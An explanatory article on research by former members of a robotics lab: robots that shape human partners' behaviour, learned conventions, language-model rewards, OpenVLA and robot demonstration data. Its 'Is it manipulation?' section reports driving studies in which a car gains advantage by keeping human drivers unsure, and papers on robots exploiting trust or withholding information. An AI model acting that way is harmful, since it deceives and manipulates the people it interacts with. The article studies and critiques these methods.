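I(u_H; θ | x) = H(u_H | x) − H(u_H | x, θ)

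where u_H is the person's action, θ the robot's learned parameters and H the entropy from Bıyık's question-choosing rule. The quantity is high when the person's teaching depends on what the robot has learned. The approach has limits: by Losey's account, communication isn't worth the effort if performance can barely improve or if the person struggles to understand the signal.

### Influence that wears off

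LILI was designed for partners who change strategy by a fixed rule, but people can change the rule as well. Losey and two Virginia Tech colleagues, Sagar Parekh and Soheil Habibian, addressed this in *RILI* (2022) by training a robot with several kinds of changing partner before it met a person. In their user study, the robot earned more reward than one using an earlier method with all three kinds of partner. But the researchers told participants which pattern to follow, so the study could not show how people change on their own. Parekh and Losey developed the method further in *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (2022).

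In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) measured how people adapt to a simulated car over repeated meetings. The car used a standard method that treats each meeting as a new game in which the car moves first and the human responds in their own best interest. Over 36 meetings, 45 people online and 10 at a steering wheel gradually stopped giving way to it.

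Their solution gives the robot two hidden variables to track. The person's current strategy is z, and φ governs how that strategy changes:

next z = g₁(state, both agents' actions, z, φ)

next φ = g₂(state, both agents' actions, φ)

An aggressive merge might make a driver brake today (a change in z) and teach them that this car always merges (a change in φ). The robot accounts for both changes when it plans. Exact planning is usually too slow, so Sagheb and colleagues also tried a shortcut that rewards the robot for keeping the person unsure of its goal. With this shortcut, a drone switched at random between bold and cautious crossings. Eleven people crossed the drone's path 25 times under each method, and it spent less time backing away with the shortcut than with the standard method.

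Twenty people then each drove alongside a simulated car 180 times. The full method still slowed them after 30 meetings on each type of road, while the standard method lost its effect. Adding random noise to the standard car's actions did not prevent this. Participants found the full method's car the hardest to predict and felt they had to change their own driving the most.

Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, try to limit that cost. (Losey is a co-author.) Their car minimises

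β × (influence cost) + (1 − β) × (trust cost)

The influence cost is low when the human is unsure whether the car will yield, and the trust cost is low when the human can tell that it will. An adaptive version sets β to 1 if fewer than 60% of recent merges succeeded or if the human seems to expect the car to yield. Otherwise, it sets β to 0.

Thirty people each drove against three versions of the car, with 20 merges per version. The adaptive car held drivers back about as well as the pure-influence car. These were the median ratings out of 7:

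| Version | Trust | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Trust only | 5 | 5 |
| Adaptive | 3 | 4 |
| Influence only | 2 | 2 |

The adaptive car did better than the car designed only to influence drivers, but its trust rating of 3 is still below the middle of the scale. The trust-only car was both predictable and polite, so it is unclear from the ratings which trait people liked. Testing a predictable but assertive car would separate the effects of the two traits, and Mun and colleagues did this only in simulation. That car held drivers back no better than the polite car, and the researchers concluded that influence depends on unpredictability. But they had programmed the simulated driver to become cautious when unsure and aggressive when sure, so the result largely followed from that choice.

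### Is it manipulation?

Sagheb and colleagues call a robot's policy influential if it earns the robot more reward than its original policy and makes the person behave differently. The definition does not include the person's reward. In their driving study, the car gained points for slowing the participant, and the participant gained points for getting ahead. Except when they crashed, the game was zero-sum. A car that wins by keeping the participant uncertain is manipulating them in the ordinary sense.

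The defence is that influence is unavoidable. A car that never gets anyone to yield cannot merge into heavy traffic. Influence can also protect people, as when it slows drivers before a construction site. Sagheb and colleagues warn that unregulated influence could harm people, for instance by making drivers more aggressive, and present their framework as a way to control it. The designer chooses the reward, and the mathematics would also work if the reward included the person's interests.

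*Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (2019), which Losey wrote with Sadigh at Stanford, starts from people's tendency to read a robot's actions as honest evidence of its goal. A robot that accounts for this can choose actions for their effect on what people believe. This could enable deception, but in the user study it led the robot to communicate more and got people more involved in the task. *Should Collaborative Robots Be Transparent?* (2024), by Sagheb, Soham Gandhi and Losey, considers a person and a robot with the same goal. Even then, the team sometimes does better if the robot withholds information, particularly when the interaction is short or the person is slow to learn from the robot's actions.

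A robot can thus help a person by hiding information, or inform them by shaping their beliefs. Both defences are strongest when the robot and the person want the same thing, which they did not in the driving studies. The driving studies provide the group's best evidence of lasting influence. People in them noticed the unpredictability, and those in the BAIT study disliked it.

### Shih on rules and conventions

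Shih studied games in which partners share a score, so neither gains by outwitting the other, but they still have to settle on a convention. *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, which Shih and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine learning conference in 2021, separates what the game requires from what a particular partner does. A basketball player who changes teams, for example, still knows how to dribble but has to learn new hand signals.

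Shih's agent has one network module for the task, shared across all partners, and a small module for each partner. The agent multiplies the two modules' action probabilities and rescales the result. Suppose that, in the dishwasher example, half of all partners leave the top rack to the arm and the other half leave the bottom rack. The task module should give each rack a probability of 0.5 and the floor a probability of 0. If one owner's module gives the top rack 0.9 and the bottom rack 0.1, the combined policy uses the racks with those same probabilities and never uses the floor.

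Without a constraint, the shared task module could absorb one partner's habits, so training pulls it towards the average of the strategies that work across partners. With a new partner, the agent keeps the task module and learns only a new partner module. With a familiar partner and a new task, it can reuse the partner module without further practice together. Shih and colleagues tested this on a simple choice game, a block-placing task and Hanabi, a card game in which players can see everyone's cards but their own.

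The average is useful only if the training partners differ. Agents that practise with copies of themselves often settle on similar, arbitrary conventions. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), Bidipta Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh trained each new convention to score well with itself and badly with the conventions already found. An agent could cheat by recognising an unfamiliar partner and sabotaging the game. To prevent this, the researchers started some practice games from positions that a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar partners had reached, and rewarded the agent for playing well from them. An agent trained on the resulting conventions adapted to people in the cooking game Overcooked, and scored higher with them than human partners did.

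It is unclear whether Xie continued any of this work at Google DeepMind, or whether Shih did at Anthropic. The lab listings don't include projects, so they can't be used to attribute publications to either job.

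## Kwon, Karamcheti, Belkhale and Cui on language and data for robots

A robot can infer what its partner is doing from the partner's movements, but the partner can also say what they want. Minae Kwon used such statements to train agents for goals that are hard to write as a formula.

### A language model as the judge

Someone might want an agent that negotiates on their behalf in a "versatile" style. Learning a reward function for versatility from labelled examples can take hundreds of them. Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, had a language model supply the reward instead. (This Xie is Sang Michael Xie, not Annie Xie.)

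Before training, the user describes the goal or gives a few examples, which can include short explanations. Training then repeats four steps:

1. The agent plays one episode, such as a whole negotiation.
2. A program builds a prompt from a description of the task, the user's description or examples, a text version of the episode, and a question asking whether the agent behaved as the user wanted.
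3. The language model answers, and a program turns "yes" into a reward of 1 and "no" into 0.
4. The agent updates its policy by ordinary reinforcement learning and plays again.

The language model was GPT-3, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the second player refuses, neither gets anything. The agent had to learn which splits its user would refuse. Given ten examples, GPT-3 was about as accurate as a small conventional model trained on them. Given one example with an explanation, GPT-3 stayed accurate, but the conventional model did not. Without the explanation, GPT-3's accuracy dropped by 32% on average.

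For four classic two-player games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, the prompt named a goal such as equal rewards but gave no examples. GPT-3 averaged 61% accuracy, compared with 19% when the prompt left out the goal. Its accuracy usually fell when the researchers shuffled the payoffs, probably because it had seen the standard versions of the games in training.

The hardest task was a negotiation over books, hats and balls, with three examples of the desired style. GPT-3 labeled 90% of episodes correctly, and the conventional model 50%. Agents trained on GPT-3's answers negotiated in the right style 80% of the time, close to the 84% for agents trained on the true definition of each style. Agents trained on the conventional model's answers did so 33% of the time. For the versatile style, the conventional model answered "no" 96% of the time. This made it look fairly accurate, since most negotiations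 weren't versatile, but it gave agents few rewards to learn from.

Ten people also chose their own styles and labelled three negotiations each. They rated the resulting agents 3.7 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.6 for agents trained with the labels reversed. The labels clearly affected how the agents negotiated, but agents trained on reversed labels are a weak baseline.

Kwon and colleagues wanted to move beyond text and yes-or-no rewards. Robometer, from Bıyık's group, later did both by scoring progress in videos. Another approach is to have the language model write the reward function as code. The *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats this as the main alternative to having the model give the rewards itself. An advantage of code is that a person can read and fix it.

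Kwon already had experience with negotiation, having worked in 2021 on language agents for Cicero, Facebook's system for playing the board game Diplomacy. Kwon finished a dissertation called *Scaling Human Feedback* in December 2023 and then joined Anthropic, in a role that Stanford ILIAD doesn't specify.

### From a joystick to OpenVLA

Siddharth Karamcheti used language to change what a joystick does. Losey's latent actions gave a joystick two learned directions of movement. But if the gripper reached a bookshelf with its book at a slight angle, neither direction might straighten it. *No, to the Right* (Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2023) lets the user fix this with a remark such as "tilt down a little bit". The joystick then controls the tilt until the user cancels the correction with a button.

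The robot's action is

a = B(state, language) × z

where z is the joystick's position, two numbers, and a is a change in the gripper's position and angle, six numbers. B is a table of six rows and two columns, and each column is the movement that one joystick direction produces. A new remark changes B immediately.

GPT-3 sorted the remarks by whether their meaning depended on where the objects were, as it does for "towards the blue marker" but not for "tilt down". The system ignored the scene when the meaning didn't depend on it, so it could learn "to the left" from one demonstration instead of needing several in different scenes. The researchers recorded only 50 demonstrations of whole tasks, plus less than two hours of corrections.

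Twelve students used the system for desk tasks such as opening a drawer by its small knob. They grasped objects, moved them and finished tasks more often than they did with latent actions that took a single instruction. They also did better on all three counts than a robot that imitated the demonstrations on its own, but that robot might have done much better with more data, since fifty demonstrations are very few for a robot working alone. Some students also did most of the task through corrections, moving the robot along one axis at a time, which is the tedious control that latent actions were supposed to replace.

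Karamcheti's best-known project used far more data and had nobody at the controls. *OpenVLA* (2024), which he led jointly with Moo Jin Kim and Karl Pertsch, introduced a vision-language-action model that anyone can download and retrain. Given a camera image and an instruction such as "put the blue mug on the top rack", it produces a movement as follows:

1. Two image encoders turn each small patch of the image into a list of numbers. One is better at recognising what things are, and the other captures more spatial detail.
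2. A small network converts these lists into the form that a language model uses for words.
3. Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, processes the patches and the instruction, then outputs seven tokens. (A token is normally a word or part of one.)
4. A program converts the tokens into seven numbers: three for the gripper's movement, three for its rotation and one for opening or closing it.

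For this to work, the researchers divided the range of each number into 256 equal bins and gave each bin a token, replacing the 256 least-used tokens in Llama's vocabulary. If the gripper moves at most 2.56 cm to either side per step, each bin is 0.2 mm wide. The researchers excluded the top and bottom 1% of values from the range because a few extreme movements would have made every bin wider. After each movement, the camera takes a new image and the process repeats, about six times a second on a powerful consumer graphics card.

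OpenVLA trained for 14 days on 64 processors, using 970,000 demonstrations from Open X-Embodiment, a collection pooled from many labs' robots. It was compared mainly with RT-2-X, a closed model with 55 billion parameters. Over 29 tasks on two kinds of robot, OpenVLA's success rate was 16.5 percentage points higher. The two models were about equal on one of the robots, and RT-2-X was better at instructions that depended on knowledge from the internet. OpenVLA had almost three times as many demonstrations to train on, and its data was cleaned more carefully, so the result doesn't show that the smaller model was better for its size. OpenVLA still usually succeeded less than 90% of the time.

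Many later models build on OpenVLA, according to *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), but the design has since changed. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) replaced OpenVLA's 256 bins with continuous numbers. According to *OpenEAI-Platform* (2026), most such models used a vision-language model of 2 to 4 billion parameters by mid-2026. They often add a separate network that starts from random noise and refines it into a movement.

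### Toyota, Walden and Georgia Tech

The Toyota Research Institute helped fund OpenVLA, and Karamcheti went to work there after the doctorate. The institute was developing *large behavior models*, policies that each learn many tasks together. Barreiros, Beaulieu and colleagues (2025) evaluated them in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*. Karamcheti is not among that study's first authors.

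Walden Robotics, where Karamcheti then led autonomy research, runs its robots on the same kind of model. The robots have a humanoid upper body on wheels, which makes it easier for them to stop safely near people. The Next Web reported that they had worked in a North American Toyota plant since February 2026, loading car parts and cleaning machinery, and that one worked eight-hour shifts alongside people. This is good evidence that Walden's robots can do paid work, but the article doesn't give a success rate or describe Karamcheti's role in the project.

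At Georgia Tech, Karamcheti plans to study robots that work with people. He complains that videos of robots folding laundry show them "without a single person around them". In an interview with Georgia Tech, he argued that raising a robot's success rate from 95% to 99% takes much more data than raising it from 90% to 95%. He would instead deploy the robot at 95%, with a person nearby, and have it ask for help and learn from the answers.

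At a 95% success rate, a robot that attempts 200 tasks in a shift would fail about ten times, compared with twice at 99%. Ten interruptions may be acceptable when the robot is sorting parts. The plan is less suitable for jobs where one failure is expensive, and it depends on the robot noticing that it needs help.

### Which demonstrations to copy

Suneel Belkhale studied what makes a demonstration useful for training a robot. In *Data Quality in Imitation Learning*, Belkhale, Cui and Sadigh (2023) argued that demonstrations should be consistent in their actions as well as varied in the states they cover. The usual advice was to cover as many states as possible, so that the robot would rarely encounter an unfamiliar one. Consistency matters because, if half the demonstrators pick up a wine glass by the stem and half by the rim, a robot that averages the two will miss both.

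They proved a limit on how far the robot's states can drift from the demonstrator's over a task of H steps:

drift ≤ (1/H) × Σₜ (H − t) × (average gap between their actions at step t)

Drift and gap are both KL divergences, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The first of 100 steps (t = 0) has a weight of 100 and the last has a weight of 1, because an early mistake has longer to grow.

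The researchers simulated an arm putting a nut on a peg to separate the effects of consistency and coverage. In one version, random disturbances pushed the arm off course and the demonstrator responded correctly. In another, the demonstrator's actions contained random errors. The disturbances and errors spread the arm's states about equally widely. When demonstrations were scarce, the robot learned much less from the demonstrator who made errors. Disturbances helped up to a point, after which the examples were spread too thinly.

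Robots trained on 100 human demonstrations from better operators put a nut on a peg 36% of the time, compared with 12% for average operators and 2% for the worst. The researchers' measure of consistency didn't explain this gap, because the worst operators scored best on it. Those operators had gripped different parts of the nut, and a measure calculated one moment at a time probably misses such differences.

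Hejna, Mirchandani and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Data Curation with Mutual Information Estimators*, built on this work with a score for each demonstration. The score estimates how much the demonstration contributes to

I(S; A) = H(A) − H(A | S)

where S is the state, A the action and H entropy, as in Bıyık's rule for choosing questions. The value is high when the actions are varied overall but easy to predict from the state. Without the first term, a robot that always did the same thing would get an excellent score.

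The method compresses states and actions into short codes and estimates the score from how closely the codes cluster. It then averages the score over each whole demonstration, because the moment when the gripper closes is hard to predict but essential. In a simulated task of moving a can, removing low-scoring demonstrations raised success by more than 10% compared with using all 300. On the nut task, it was the only method tested that did better than using all the demonstrations. One weakness is that long pauses can earn a good score, because a robot standing still is very predictable.

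Hejna did this work as a student researcher at Google DeepMind. Annie Xie, who was working there by then, is a co-author, so at least one of Xie's projects at the company is public.

Yuchen Cui has continued the work on data quality at UCLA. *Learning from the Best* (2026), which the UCLA Robot Intelligence Lab lists under Soham Kulkarni, Raayan Dhar and Cui, rates demonstrations by their smoothness. Jerky movement can mean the operator was unsure, although a smooth movement can still go to the wrong place.

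### RT-H and corrections in words

Belkhale's other main idea was to have a robot describe its next movement in words before making it. Belkhale, Ding and colleagues (2024) used this in *RT-H*, a Google DeepMind and Stanford project. The robot's model first predicts a phrase for the next motion, such as "move arm forward". It then uses that phrase, the image and the task to choose the exact action.

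A program generated more than 2,500 training phrases from the robot's recorded movements, so nobody had to write labels. The phrases help because "pour a cup" and "pick up a can" are worded differently but begin with the same motions, so demonstrations of one can help with the other. On eight difficult kitchen tasks, with ten attempts at each, RT-H succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 25% for RT-2, the same kind of model without the phrases. Replacing the phrases with arbitrary numbers made the results much worse, so the words themselves were useful.

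A person can also correct the robot by typing a different phrase while it works. The model adapts the phrase to the scene, so "move arm left" can mean lining up an oatmeal packet with a bowl. RT-H then continues by itself and can learn from the correction, whereas with *No, to the Right* the user still had to steer after correcting the robot.

Training on 30 corrected episodes per task raised RT-H's success rate from 40% to 63%. People corrected RT-2 by taking over the arm with a virtual-reality controller. After training on 30 of these episodes per task, its success rate fell from 25% to 13%. Belkhale and colleagues suspect that the human movements were too different from those the model had trained on. This fits the earlier finding about consistency, since a typed correction leaves the exact movement to the robot. But the two models started from different success rates and had only one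 round of corrections, so remote control might do better with more rounds. RT-H also got worse at one task, where it tended to get stuck closing its gripper.

Belkhale went to Figure AI, which makes humanoid robots. ILIAD's publications list includes two 2026 papers that Belkhale co-wrote, one about evaluating general-purpose robot policies and one about transferring skills between different robots. Both are collaborations with the lab, so they don't show what Belkhale does at Figure.

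### Would more data be enough?

Sorting demonstrations or correcting a robot by hand may seem like wasted effort if the robot can learn from a million demonstrations, and some evidence supports this. When Hejna and colleagues taught a real arm to put a pen in a cup, training on all 60 demonstrations worked slightly better than training on only the best-scoring half, even though half of the 60 were deliberately bad. They think this harder task needed more examples of any quality.

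It is less clear whether DROID, a set of 76,000 demonstrations from 13 institutions, made OpenVLA worse. Hejna and colleagues say it did, but the OpenVLA team is more cautious. Their model was still poor at predicting DROID's actions late in training, so they removed the data for the final third as a precaution. They thought a larger model, or giving DROID more weight, might have solved the problem.

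Careful teaching is more worthwhile when each demonstration is hard to collect. Robots trained on the half of the demonstrations that Hejna selected did better on all the real tasks, including the pen task, than robots trained on a random half. Training on 240 corrected episodes raised RT-H's success rate by 23 percentage points, even though it had already trained on 100,000 demonstrations. Corrections can be this efficient because they show the robot what to do in the situations where it fails, which the original demonstrations may not include.

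However, these experiments are small by 2026 standards. Hejna's largest test of a trained policy used 1,000 demonstrations, and RT-H failed most of the time before correction, which left plenty of room to improve. Selecting demonstrations may matter less for a model trained on millions of them, and a better robot will make fewer mistakes for people to correct. If Karamcheti is right about how much it takes to gain the last few per cent, human help will be most valuable in correcting the mistakes that remain.

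People can give that help only if they can still do the task themselves. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026), by Megha Srivastava with Cui, Sadigh and others, studies how to stop AI assistance from eroding people's skills. Making users more capable is now one of the UCLA Robot Intelligence Lab's aims.
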